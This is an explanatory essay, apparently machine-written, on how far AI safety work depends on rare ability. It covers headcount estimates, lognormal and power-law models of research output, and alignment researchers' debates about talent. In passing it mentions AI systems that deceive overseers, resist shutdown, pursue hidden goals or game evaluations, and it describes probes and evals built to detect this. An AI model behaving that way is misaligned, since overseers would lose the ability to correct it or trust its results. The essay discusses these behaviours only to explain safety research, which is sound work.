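# How far AI safety work depends on rare ability: technical research, evaluation design, coordination and outreach

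## The kinds of AI safety work and what "rare ability" could mean

AI safety is research and practical work to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. A central concern is that developers may build highly capable systems whose aims differ from what people want, and then be unable to correct or stop them. *Alignment* is the effort to give such systems the intended aims. The field also deals with misuse, such as using AI to help make biological weapons, and with the rules under which companies develop and release AI.

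NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes the field as a coalition of camps whose priorities sometimes clash. Some researchers focus only on whether models do what they are supposed to do. Others worry about existential risks, such as a system that deceives its overseers or resists shutdown. Critics see talk of existential risk as a distraction from harm already under way, including biased systems and the exploitation of workers who train the models. Most published arguments about talent come from people concerned with existential risk, so the figures below reflect their view of the field.

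People disagree about how much of this work needs rare ability. Some think a few exceptional minds will decide the outcome. They argue that the main problems are unsolved, that nobody knows how to divide them into routine parts, and that a thousand competent researchers may not find the idea that one exceptional person would. They cite Isaac Newton, who did not need a research team. Others think the field mostly lacks people of ordinary competence to run tests, manage projects, hire staff and explain findings to legislators. They can point to the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people, few of them with Newton's ability. Neither example proves much, because AI safety includes both kinds of work.

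### What the work consists of

*Conceptual research* happens mostly on paper and aims to state a problem precisely enough that someone could solve it. A typical task concerns an AI system that can pursue its goal only while it is running. The researcher tries to write a decision rule that makes the system neither resist shutdown nor try to provoke it, then looks for a case where the rule fails. The result may be a proof or a counterexample, but often it is only a clearer question.

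*Empirical research and engineering* starts with an actual model. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a branch called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers use light tools to look inside a model instead of reverse-engineering all of it. One such tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. To detect hidden goals, a researcher might train one copy of a model to pursue a secret aim, record its activations and those of an ordinary copy, and train a probe to tell the two apart. The real test is whether the probe works on a different model. Much of the labour is plain engineering, such as keeping runs from crashing, storing data, and finding bugs that make early results look better than they are.

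An *evaluation*, or eval, consists of tasks, software and scoring that test what an AI system can do or tends to do. The categories in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* include autonomy (whether a model can complete long, complex tasks by itself), knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons, and a model's understanding of its own internal states. The designer of an autonomy eval might choose a job that takes a skilled programmer a day, rebuild it in a sealed computing environment and write a program to score the result. The designer must then look for ways to get full marks without doing the job, because a model may find them too. The review concedes that testers by default sample only a small part of a vast space of possible behaviour.

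*Policy* work is the attempt to turn findings into rules. If a legislature wants AI developers to report dangerous incidents, for example, somebody has to define an incident, set a reporting deadline, and find out which agency has the staff to read the reports. Some policy people do legal or technical research at think tanks, while others lobby, work in government or write internal rules at AI companies.

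*Operations* is the work that keeps an organisation running, such as contracts, payroll, recruitment and events. *Field-building* is the work of bringing people and money into the field and directing them to where they are useful. The two overlap. When a fellowship offers thirty places and thousands of people apply, a field-builder designs the selection, recruits the mentors and later helps graduates find jobs, while operations staff sign the lease, arrange the visas and pay the stipends. A person who does either is usually called a *generalist*.

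*Outreach and writing* present AI safety to people outside the field, or to people inside it who do not normally talk to one another. Dony Christie, a community organiser, held a picnic in a San Francisco park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping that employees of both AI companies might meet there and "work out a deal". According to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), a couple of dozen people came over the afternoon, from start-ups, large technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups. Explaining a technical result to readers without a technical background is also outreach, but it requires much more technical knowledge.

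A single project usually mixes several of these kinds of work. Rishub Jain, formerly of Google, co-founded the nonprofit Sampura Research, which plans to build a "judge", a system in which people and AI check AI models for weaknesses. NDTV Profit reports that he and his co-founder have raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million in pledges, and that the group wants a leaderboard to compare its judge with AI-only judges and with human reviewers. Such a venture needs fund-raising, hiring, engineering and evaluation design before it has results, and a founder might be exceptional at one of these and only adequate at the rest.

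### How many people do it

A detailed count from September 2025 put the number of people working on AI safety at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same compiler had earlier estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. The compiler listed organisations and made rough estimates of their staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley replied that his centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge suggested that its figure was too high, because perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the relevant questions.

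*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says 1,100 is probably an undercount because it includes only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. The guide estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can compete with humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Another 80,000 Hours guide, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, puts the figure at "probably around 1,000", but counts only people working on alignment and control, where control means keeping an AI system in check even if its aims are wrong. It adds that for many other AI risks the number of workers is in the tens. The two estimates do not contradict each other, because their definitions differ, but risks with a few dozen workers each do not obviously account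 for the difference.

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* (Topaz et al., 2026) divides the field differently, into a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. Much of the conflict with the 2025 count of 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers comes from how each source classifies people. The 2025 count separates technical from non-technical organisations, so it counts a scholar of AI law as non-technical and the office manager of an interpretability laboratory as technical. Topaz et al. separate research from all other work, which makes the scholar a researcher and the office manager a generalist.

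The lists behind the 2025 count allow a rough conversion. Of the 489 people on the non-technical list, about 160 belong to organisations that the compiler labelled as research. On the technical list, about 50 of the 620 active staff belong to MATS, Constellation and LISA, which mainly train, house or support researchers. Switching each group to the other category gives about 730 researchers and 380 others. This method is crude because it reclassifies whole organisations rather than individuals, but the number of non-researchers now agrees with "a few hundred".

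The first number still falls well short of a few thousand, and this disagreement must be about who belongs to the field. The 2025 list has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and it leaves out academics who study the same questions under another name. A broader definition would add many more lab staff and academics. Trainees may account for some of the remaining gap, since about twenty research fellowships expected to take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. However, that is a full year's intake, and many of the fellows stay only a few months or work part-time, so adding them to permanent staff would inflate the total. Topaz and the co-authors mention their figure in passing and give no method, so it is more useful as an impression of proportions from people who run training programmes than as a count.

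The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would have reached about 750 by the autumn of 2026 under the 2025 definition. A reasonable estimate is therefore somewhat more than 1,100 people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and a few thousand under a wider definition. Researchers are the majority in either case.

### Four claims about uneven talent

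The claim that talent in AI safety is unevenly distributed can mean that people differ in ability, or that their results differ. It can also refer to *scarcity*, having too few suitable candidates for the available posts, whatever the cause. Or it can refer to *marginal value*, the amount one more person of a given kind adds to the field's total results. If V(n) is the total results with n such people, marginal value is V(n + 1) − V(n), which can be tiny even when the average contribution, V(n)/n, is large.

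An invented organisation that tests AI models shows how each of these claims can hold while the other three fail.

Two testers at an organization run the same 200 prompts every week and record the answers. One is a far better programmer and could do much more than the job requires, but this doesn't affect the results, because both finish by Friday with equal accuracy. Forty good people applied for the last opening. With only 200 prompts to run, a third tester would have nothing to do.

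An organisation has two researchers, who are equally able. They had two promising leads and tossed a coin to decide who would take which. One lead became a method that every AI company now uses, and the other came to nothing. The organisation could easily hire another researcher as good as these two, but it has no use for one because both leads are exhausted.

The bookkeeper's post has been empty for a year because the organisation offers half the going salary. The work is not hard, and all trained bookkeepers would do it about equally well. The vacancy does little damage because the director does the accounts on Friday afternoons.

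Meanwhile the organisation has 4,000 unread transcripts of model behaviour, and it publishes nothing until a person has read them. Any careful graduate can read about fifty a day, and nobody does it much faster or better. The money for the post arrived only this week. The first person hired will clear the backlog in about four months, which will let the organisation publish all the stalled findings. One more person therefore adds a great deal, even though the work needs no unusual ability and the post is easy to fill.

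Real cases are less clear-cut, so the claims are easy to confuse, for example when pay is low. Marketplace spoke to Matthew Khoriaty, who had turned down a software engineering job at Amazon with a salary of nearly $200,000 for a fellowship at Pivotal, an AI safety nonprofit, that paid a third as much. Many people could presumably do his work, but fewer would do it for that pay. An employer who sees only the shortage of applicants may conclude that the ability is rare. Policy jobs may also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a home in Washington or Brussels, and each requirement rules out able candidates without making the work harder.

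A small head count does not by itself show that one more worker would make a big difference. 80,000 Hours compares its estimate of a few thousand people working on AI risks with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental organisation, and the more than 8,000 of the World Health Organisation, and infers that each additional person working on AI risks can make a bigger difference. The inference is sound if newcomers can find useful work. But a field may be small because few funders pay for it or because few people reach the threshold, the minimum ability at which a person's work in a role becomes useful, and the head count is compatible with either explanation. Paying for one more competent person may achieve a lot if funding is the obstacle, but if the threshold is the obstacle, adding someone below it achieves almost nothing, however neglected the problem.

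Topaz and co-authors argue that generalists are harder to find than researchers and that the shortage holds the field back, a claim covered in the later discussion of running organisations. They are more careful than most, however, in that they expressly decline to rank the impact of the two groups.

Unequal research results are not enough to show that a few exceptional minds will decide the outcome. Several mechanisms can turn modest differences in ability into a heavy-tailed distribution of results, in which a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total. A celebrated paper may also owe much to a lucky lead, a good supervisor or early access to a model. Someone who read only the publication lists of the two coin-tossing researchers would wrongly conclude that one was far more able than the other.

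## How small differences in ability can become large differences in results

Modest differences in ability can become large differences in results most simply by multiplying. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley used this idea to explain why some scientists publish much more than others. He suggested that a researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and persist through the revisions. Someone who completely lacks any one of these abilities publishes nothing, so Shockley multiplied the eight abilities instead of adding them. In his model, a researcher who is 10% better than a colleague at all eight produces about 2.1 times as much (1.1⁸), and one who is 50% better produces about 26 times as much.

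In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), a review of research on unequal performance, Daniel and Todd point out that Shockley offered this as speculation. He also guessed that people may differ slightly in how many ideas they can keep in mind at once. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of ideas, so five ideas can form 26 combinations of two or more, while seven can form 120.

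### The lognormal model

If output Y is the product of several skill levels, then log Y is the sum of their logarithms. A sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve, as long as none of them dominates. A quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a *lognormal* distribution. The inequality of this distribution depends only on σ, the standard deviation of log Y.

The share of total output that comes from the top fraction p of people is

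Φ(σ − z)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the point on that curve with a fraction p above it (the normal quantile at 1 − p). To derive this, write Y = exp(μ + σZ), where Z is a standard normal variable. The average of Y is exp(μ + σ²/2). The part of that average contributed by people with Z above z is exp(μ + σ²/2) × Φ(σ − z), and dividing one by the other leaves Φ(σ − z).

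For the top 1% of people, z is 2.33, and they produce about 3% of all output at σ = 0.5, 9% at σ = 1 and 37% at σ = 2. Multiplication can therefore produce very different degrees of inequality, so an employer learns little from knowing only that output is lognormal.

σ depends on how many skills matter and how much people differ in each. Suppose eight independent skills matter, and people vary equally in all of them. For σ to be 0.5, a person one standard deviation above average in a skill must be about 19% better at it than a typical person. For σ to be 1, that person must be 42% better, and for σ to be 2, twice as good. If only two skills matter and people differ by about 15% in each, σ is 0.21 and the top 1% produce 1.7% of the total, so the distribution is hardly heavy-tailed.

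However, people who do well at one cognitive task tend to do well at others. This correlation makes the tail heavier because the same people get several high factors. If the logarithms of the eight skills correlate at 0.3 with one another, σ in the earlier case rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and the share of the top 1% rises from 3% to 7%.

Whether skills multiply is disputed. Psychologists have compared the two models in ordinary jobs, and Daniel and Todd cite a 2017 meta-analysis in which adding traits fitted performance better than multiplying them. If the eight skills with 42% differences are averaged instead of multiplied, the top 1% produce a little over 1% of output instead of 9%.

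Small differences in ability are more likely to produce large differences in results in long projects where one mistake ruins the outcome. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If building a test of an AI system takes ten steps and each has to be right, someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in about 60% of such projects, while someone who gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed in about 11%. The gap shrinks if a colleague reviews each step or the builder can go back and fix mistakes.

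### What prediction does to the tail

*Ex post* differences appear after the results are in, while *ex ante* differences could have been predicted beforehand. Employers have to choose people before their results exist, so they can't base hiring decisions on the 37% at σ = 2, which is an ex post figure.

Suppose the employer scores each candidate, perhaps from a test or earlier work, and the score correlates r with log output. If scores and log output both follow bell curves, a candidate who scores x standard deviations above average has an expected output proportional to exp(rσx). Expected output is then also lognormal, with rσ in place of σ, and the top-scoring 1% of candidates can expect to produce Φ(rσ − z) of the total. At σ = 2 and r = 0.5, that is Φ(1 − 2.33), or about 9%.

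| σ | 99th percentile as a multiple of the median | Share of the actual top 1% | Share of the predicted top 1%, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3% | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 3% |
| 2 | 105 | 37% | 9% |

The employer in the last row still does well, since the chosen candidates produce nine times the average. But an employer who plans for 37 times the average will get only about a quarter of the output they expected.

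The share of output produced by the predicted top 1% depends heavily on r, and psychologists disagree about its value even for ordinary jobs. Daniel and Todd report estimates of 0.22, 0.51 and 0.65 for the correlation between general mental ability and job performance, which differ partly because of different statistical corrections. If these were correlations with log output at σ = 2, the predicted top 1% would produce 3%, 10% or 15% of the total. The studies used ordinary measures of performance, however, so the estimates are not quite correlations with log output. How well hiring tests work in AI safety is a separate question, discussed later.

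A measure can also predict results without capturing what makes them so unequal. Daniel and Todd illustrate this with a lottery. Buying more tickets predicts winning more on average, but someone with three tickets can expect only three times as much as someone with one, even though a few players win nearly all the money. If ability works like the number of tickets, results will differ enormously in ways that no selector could have foreseen.

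In *How much do people differ in productivity?*, 80,000 Hours' summary of the review, Todd accepts that forward-looking differences are usually smaller than past records suggest. But he says that in a field such as scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make a reader's expected output "several times higher". That looks too high, because in the lognormal model with rσ = 1, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th multiplies expected output by about 1.6, and moving to the 95th multiplies it by 2.2. In the review's figures for scientists' career citations, the 90th percentile is 1.5 times the 80th, even though those figures measure past results rather than expected output.

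Someone who does not know how heavy the tail is should use an estimate between those for light and heavy tails. If σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 are equally likely, and average output is the same in both cases, the top 1%'s expected share of output is about 20%. Daniel and Todd similarly argue that uncertainty should move people partway towards acting as if ex ante differences were heavy-tailed.

### How unequal results are in other fields

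Daniel and Todd collected figures from many fields on the share of the total that goes to those at the top. Among companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the total value. Among novelists with at least six weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, the top 1% account for 46% of the weeks. In 2005 the top 1% of earners worldwide received 21% of income. Among scientists with long careers, the top 1% receive about 7% of citations and write 4% of papers.

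The review gives the top 1% of workers 3.7% of total output in jobs such as cooking and 3% in jobs such as delivering mail. These figures appear to be a mistake. The first would make output almost as unequal among cooks as the number of papers is among scientists. But the same review puts the 99th percentile for cooks at 1.7 times the median and the 99.99th at 2.2 times, so the top 1% can hardly produce more than 2% of the total. Recalculating from the review's averages and standard deviations gives about 1.8% for cooks and 1.5% for mail carriers, half the published figures. Daniel and Todd warned that they had not checked their spreadsheets thoroughly. With the correction, routine work looks more equal than they thought, and the gap between it and science is wider.

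The shares also depend on who is counted. A novelist with six weeks on the bestseller list has already done better than nearly everyone who ever wrote a novel, and a start-up's value reflects the work of a whole team. Neither figure describes an employer's comparison of two applicants.

Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, tried to find out what separates jobs with heavy tails from those without. They gathered 229 datasets containing 633,876 observations of about 625,000 people. Fifty-four of the datasets cover researchers in different disciplines, 53 cover entertainers, 38 politicians and 52 sport. The other 32 cover jobs from bank teller to lampshade sewer. They fitted each dataset with a *power law*, a distribution in which the frequency of a result x is proportional to x^(−α). Results twice as large are four times as rare when α is 2 and eight times as rare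 when α is 3, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

They then rated each job on five features and compared the ratings with α, which is lower when the tail is heavier. Tails were heavier in jobs where past success makes the next success easier (a correlation of −0.28 with α), where one person's success uses up resources that others need (−0.31), and where workers have more autonomy (−0.22). Tails were lighter where output has a ceiling (0.23). Complexity had no clear relation to tail weight (−0.07), which counts against the idea that hard intellectual work is enough to produce a heavy tail.

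In a group of 219 call-centre workers, the fastest made 9.3 calls an hour, just under twice the average. The time each call takes limits how many a worker can make. It limits revenue less, because a large sale takes about as long as a small one, and the highest revenue per hour was 4.6 times the average.

Heavy tails also occur well outside research. Another of the datasets covers 101 university fundraisers who telephoned donors for two weeks. The median caller raised 1,070 and the best raised 21,500, about 9% of the group's total. The best caller represents roughly the top 1% of the group, and the lognormal model at σ = 1 gives the top 1% about the same share. Two weeks is a short time, though, and one large donation could account for much of the best caller's total.

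The study is more useful as a catalogue than as a test of mathematical shapes. All the correlations with α are weak, and the first two features correlate so strongly with each other (0.79) that their effects are hard to separate. Dozens of the fitted values of α are exactly 3.50, which looks like a software limit. For politicians, "productivity" means years in office. Daniel and Todd gave little weight to this branch of psychology because they doubted its statistical methods.

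### Advantage that builds on itself

The 2016 study by Aguinis and colleagues takes its title from *cumulative advantage*, in which small initial differences grow because success brings more opportunities to succeed. Their example is an American football player whose job is to catch passes. After he has a good season, the quarterback throws to him more often, so he catches more passes without having become faster or more skilful. A researcher with a few early publications may likewise get a lighter teaching load, stronger collaborators and more favourable treatment from editors.

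Chance can produce a lognormal distribution of output even if everybody has the same ability. Suppose each person's output is permanently multiplied every year by a random factor whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.3, so that a good year raises output by about a third. After eleven years, the standard deviation of log output is about 1, and the top 1% produce 9% of the total. Shockley's eight skills give the same distribution, so nobody could tell from a list of results whether skill or chance produced it.

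One of the study's reviewers objected that a dataset mixing beginners with veterans would have a heavy tail anyway. Aguinis and colleagues responded by comparing college football players only with others in the same year of study. Across 34 such comparisons, α averaged 3.23, close to the average for all 229 datasets. That answers the objection for college football, but not necessarily for the 54 disciplines of research, where careers last decades.

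Separating luck from lasting differences requires following the same people over many pieces of work. Sinatra and colleagues did this for physicists in a 2016 paper in *Science*, which Daniel and Todd describe at length. They started with more than 450,000 articles published in the Physical Review journals between 1893 and 2010, and kept the 2,887 scientists who had published at least ten papers over at least twenty years, with no gap longer than five years. In their model, a paper's citations after ten years equal Q × p. Q differs between scientists but stays constant throughout a scientist's career, while p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. A simpler model in which all scientists had the same Q did not fit the data.

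Luck turned out to vary much more than Q. The top 1% of luck draws account for 8.7% of the total, and the top 1% of scientists by Q account for 3.1%. Under a lognormal distribution, these shares imply a σ of about 0.97 for luck and 0.46 for Q, so luck accounts for roughly four-fifths of the variation in the logarithm of a single paper's citations. If each scientist wrote one more paper, someone who knew every Q exactly could pick the 1% of scientists whose papers would receive about 3% of the citations, while the most-cited 1% of papers would receive about 10%.

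Over a career the luck averages out, and lasting differences become easier to see. Daniel and Todd conclude that differences in Q are the main reason total citations vary so much. But by their own figures, the number of papers varies slightly more than Q and multiplies the total in the same way, so their claim seems too strong.

Q may also reflect more than ability. A scientist who spends thirty years at a famous laboratory, or who works in a popular branch of physics, may have a high Q for that reason. Q would also include any cumulative advantage gained before the first paper. The sample leaves out everybody who quit early, so it cannot show how much ability or luck it took to have a long career.

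Early results predict later ones, but the forecasts are imprecise and take years to make. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from each scientist's first twenty papers and used it to forecast the h-index, the largest number h such that the scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. Among scientists who went on to write more than seventy papers, the forecast was off by more than two standard deviations in about 40% of cases. Estimates of Q from the first six years of a career were better than total citations at identifying future Nobel laureates. However, the method needs ten years of citations for each paper, so these estimates can't be made until sixteen years into a career.

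In a study by Agarwal and Gaulé that Daniel and Todd cite, each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils scored out of 42, was associated with 4.5% more citations later. Twenty extra points would correspond to about 2.4 times as many. The relation held even among contestants who took their doctorates at the same university, so admission to better departments does not fully explain it. This is good evidence that unusual mathematical ability is visible early and matters later, at least in a field where the work resembles the test.

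### Winner-takes-most markets and the trouble with citations

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen described markets that magnify differences in quality even when no advantage builds up over time. If a product costs almost nothing to copy and second best is a poor substitute, nearly everyone chooses the best. Suppose two researchers release free software for examining the inside of an AI model, and one version runs 5% faster. Most laboratories install the faster one, and its author ends up with thousands of users while the other has a few dozen. Without the faster version, those laboratories would have used the slower one and missed only the 5% gain in speed, so user numbers would greatly overstate the difference between the two authors.

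Citation counts also exaggerate differences in ability. When several papers make a similar point, later writers tend to cite the one that others already cite, so the second-best paper gets few citations even if it is nearly as good. A scientist with a thousand times as many citations as another is therefore not necessarily worth a thousand times as much funding.

Citation counts may also not reflect the value of AI safety work at all. A careful negative result can save other teams a year of work yet attract few citations, and a test that leads a company to delay a release may never be published. Citation counts also cannot fall below zero, so they cannot show that work did harm. A method that makes developers wrongly believe a dangerous system is safe will still gain citations if it becomes popular.

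### Objections to power-law claims about impact

The claim that impact itself follows a power law, often made by people who try to do as much good as possible, is hard to defend if taken literally. Daniel and Todd cite Clauset and colleagues (2009), who re-examined 24 datasets that earlier papers had described as power laws and ruled out that description in seven. In sixteen others, a different distribution fitted about as well. The choice between a power law and a lognormal distribution makes little difference for describing the data at hand, but it matters for extrapolation, because two curves that fit 10,000 people similarly well can give very different estimates for the best person in a million.

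*Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2024, makes a more basic objection. Its author agrees that some efforts do harm and others achieve nothing, but denies that efforts that do substantial good differ vastly in impact. Every outcome depends on many people. Even the president of the United States needs legislators, officials and a public willing to consider the policy. The author doubts that the president's impact would still be orders of magnitude greater than everyone else's once all these people got their share of the credit.

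In reply, one commenter compared impact with income. Some people earn far more than others, even though no small group earns most of the world's money, and anyone giving career advice would want to know about those differences. Another pointed out that members of Congress also depend on other people, and that there are more than five hundred of them but only one president. A third estimated the president's lifetime impact at 30 to 100 times that of an average member, then said they had meant something closer to 100. These figures are guesses, but they show that credit can be shared among many people without being shared equally.

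The essay does identify a real difficulty with the arithmetic. Suppose ten people work on a project that fails if any one of them leaves. Each can then claim credit for the whole result, and the ten claims add up to ten projects. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint results, would give each person a tenth. A statement such as "the top 1% produce 37% of the total" makes sense only if individual contributions add up to the total. Citations and donations add up this way, but contributions to preventing a catastrophe may not.

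The commenter who compared impact with income also tried to quantify the disagreement. They guessed that, among people who try at least a little to do good through their work, impact measured after the fact is between 100 and 10,000 times as high at the 99.99th percentile as at the median. If impact is lognormally distributed, this range implies a σ between about 1.2 and 2.5, and the top 1% of people would produce between 14% and 56% of the total. The essay's author replied that they did not know where to start with such an estimate.

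Part of the essay discusses how believing in huge differences may lead readers to decide that ordinary work is pointless, or that people with more impact are worth more as people. One commenter agreed that this happens but called it bad reasoning, since a person outside the top group can still do a lot of good. The commenter was also wary of rejecting a claim because of what believing it might lead to. Later that month the author softened some conclusions but stood by most of the text.

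### What is known about AI safety

Nobody appears to have measured the distribution of results in AI safety research. Figures such as "the top 1% do a third of the work" come from other fields or from intuition. Measuring the distribution would require a unit of value that people with different views of the problem could accept, and records of failed projects as well as successful ones. The field is also small. If about 600 people do technical work, the top 1% is six people, and one unexpected success or retraction could change their share considerably.

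The lognormal model may also be wrong for parts of the field. Daniel and Todd leave open whether people in a young field without established questions or methods must pass some threshold of performance to have any impact at all, and they mention some areas of AI safety as a possible case. A threshold would make results much more unequal. With σ = 1, the top 1% produce 9% of output. If only the work of the best tenth of researchers were useful, the share of the top 1% would rise to 24% without any change in ability.

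## How much ability alignment research requires: the competing estimates

Researchers disagree widely about where such a threshold lies for alignment. In March 2022 a reader of LessWrong, an online forum where many of them write, asked several of them what fraction of people could do useful alignment work if they studied the subject, found a good mentor and had the money to work full-time. The reader counted software engineers at an AI company, but not someone who did a researcher's grocery shopping. The question was asked in connection with *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of debates about the future of AI between Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and other researchers.

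Rohin Shah, of the AI company DeepMind, thought that almost anyone could *possibly* produce something useful, so he considered whom a charitable fund should pay to do this work. He said that with good mentorship, most people who could get into a doctoral programme in machine learning at any university would qualify, as would about as many others, such as strong programmers who lack some of the things universities look for. He reasoned that the mentors already had useful ideas, which their students could advance through "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for research that takes an existing framework for granted.

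Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set the bar higher. He guessed that in the short term it was about as high as for a tenure-track post at a top university. He was thinking of theoretical work like his own, and warned that he would not stand behind the estimate. In the long run he expected alignment to resemble other research areas, where some people contribute far more than others but a large field still has useful work for many. The field could not yet absorb that many people because it was trying to grow quickly without a clear idea of what to work on or a good way to test its methods.

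These two answers differ less than they seem to. Shah described who could do useful work with a mentor, while Christiano described who should get a mentor's time when it is scarce. If thirty people could all do useful work and a mentor has three places, only the best tenth get in. With fifteen places, the best half do. The bar falls even though nobody has become more able and the work is no easier. Shah, too, thought the weakest people in his group were not worth funding in 2022, because mentors were scarce.

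Christiano also thought that many more people could try the problem independently. This takes initiative and the ability to work things out alone, so it may suit some people who would make poor early employees. He added that others might be excellent hires whom no application process would identify.

Shah's estimate depends on the mentors' ideas being good. Suppose twenty students work for one mentor whose approach has a one-in-five chance of being useful. However competent the students are, there is an 80% chance that the approach fails and their work yields only what they learn about why it failed. If they instead worked for twenty mentors with unrelated ideas, each with the same one-in-five chance, the chance that at least one idea worked would be about 99%. But that would require twenty people who can each come up with an approach worth trying, and Yudkowsky doubts there are that many.

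### Yudkowsky's doubts about hiring geniuses

Yudkowsky gave a much bleaker view three months later in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. The last few items are about the people trying to prevent this. He believes the field has attracted researchers who pick problems on which they can appear to succeed, and that it cannot tell real progress from apparent progress. He says another billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise.

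Yudkowsky does not expect that paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each would produce great alignment work. He argues that they proved themselves in fields where people can quickly and easily tell good results from bad ones, and that they may do less well without that feedback. They also chose fields where others would notice their talent, which were not necessarily the fields that most needed it. Finally, he thinks alignment takes an ability so rare that any particular genius probably lacks it.

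Yudkowsky describes an ability to notice a fatal difficulty without being told about it. He says he does not understand how this ability works and cannot teach it. He suspects it is related to "security mindset", a habit of looking for ways a system could fail instead of reasons it should work.

He concedes that very talented people have better odds than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties, truly interested and well read in the subject. Whether the attempt is worth funding depends heavily on how much better those odds are. If one in twenty such people would make a core contribution, spending $5 million on each would cost $100 million per success, which is cheap if the alternative is human extinction. At one in a thousand, each success would cost $5 billion. MIRI's list doesn't estimate the odds, so it gives a reason to expect many failures but does not show that the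 attempt would be a bad bet.

Yudkowsky also objects that funders could not tell which of their geniuses had succeeded. He would have slightly more hope if somebody credibly promised large rewards for good work once it was done, while others paid promising people in advance. Those promising the rewards would then not need to predict who will do well. But someone would still have to decide which work deserved a reward, and he thinks hardly anyone can.

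He says that a core alignment researcher is someone who could have written his list unprompted. Nobody else wrote one in the years he put it off, so he concludes that humanity has only one person who can, although he allows that others may have had the knowledge without being able to write it up. He also describes a world more likely to survive, where half the physicists who would have entered string theory work on alignment instead and make real progress. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that almost nobody has the ability, unless that world also trains its physicists very differently.

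Christiano rejected the test in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He saw the list mainly as rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritise, so their failure to write one reveals little about their ability. He added that an ARC report described at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the twenty or so technical ones on the list, and that only about half of ARC's were also on the list.

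The test also has a problem. Yudkowsky writes that finding and fixing flaws in the list takes the same ability as writing it, and Christiano published a long catalogue of alleged flaws within weeks. If Christiano was right about even a few important ones, at least one other person had that ability.

Some of Christiano's objections have held up well. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by a writer who is not an alignment researcher, compares both documents with the four years of AI progress that followed and finds Christiano's more accurate. For example, Christiano expected early powerful systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine these skills in large projects alongside people, which the writer thinks is a good description of how companies train and use AI in 2026. A commenter replied that the gap between the two men's forecasts was not huge and that Christiano had made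 mistakes too. The writer also declined to judge the items about researchers, having no experience of the field. The comparison weakens the claim that only one person sees the problem clearly, although a good forecaster of AI progress is not necessarily good at alignment.

These estimates differ because Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much researchers can learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky argues that researchers will get no second try after failing with a sufficiently dangerous AI, so they must get the essentials right the first time. Christiano agrees, but thinks experiments on weaker systems can teach people a lot beforehand. If he is right, less able researchers have a better chance, because they can correct their mistakes. Still, he expects some of the most important questions to depend on unusually careful reasoning, because companies can build profitable products without solving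 alignment, and nothing will force them to notice that it is unsolved until it is too late.

### Why researchers may drift towards easier problems

Christiano also agrees with Yudkowsky that many projects miss the key difficulties, partly because people gravitate towards whatever is easiest to make progress on. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to explain how this happens. He calls it "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

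Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, with computer science degrees from a middling university. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is so hard, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to another kind of work. Bob works on debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. He gets small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth does not think Bob has helped with any problem likely to decide the outcome.

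Most researchers in a field can end up working on easy problems even if newcomers start out evenly divided between easy and hard ones. Suppose 100 people begin on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year half of those on the hard problem leave, compared with a tenth of those on the easy one. After three years, about 12 people remain on the hard problem and 73 on the easy one, so the easy problem has 85% of the researchers without anyone having been lazy or dishonest. Wentworth thinks something similar happens inside companies, where an executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will adopt whichever theory of safety seems to permit it.

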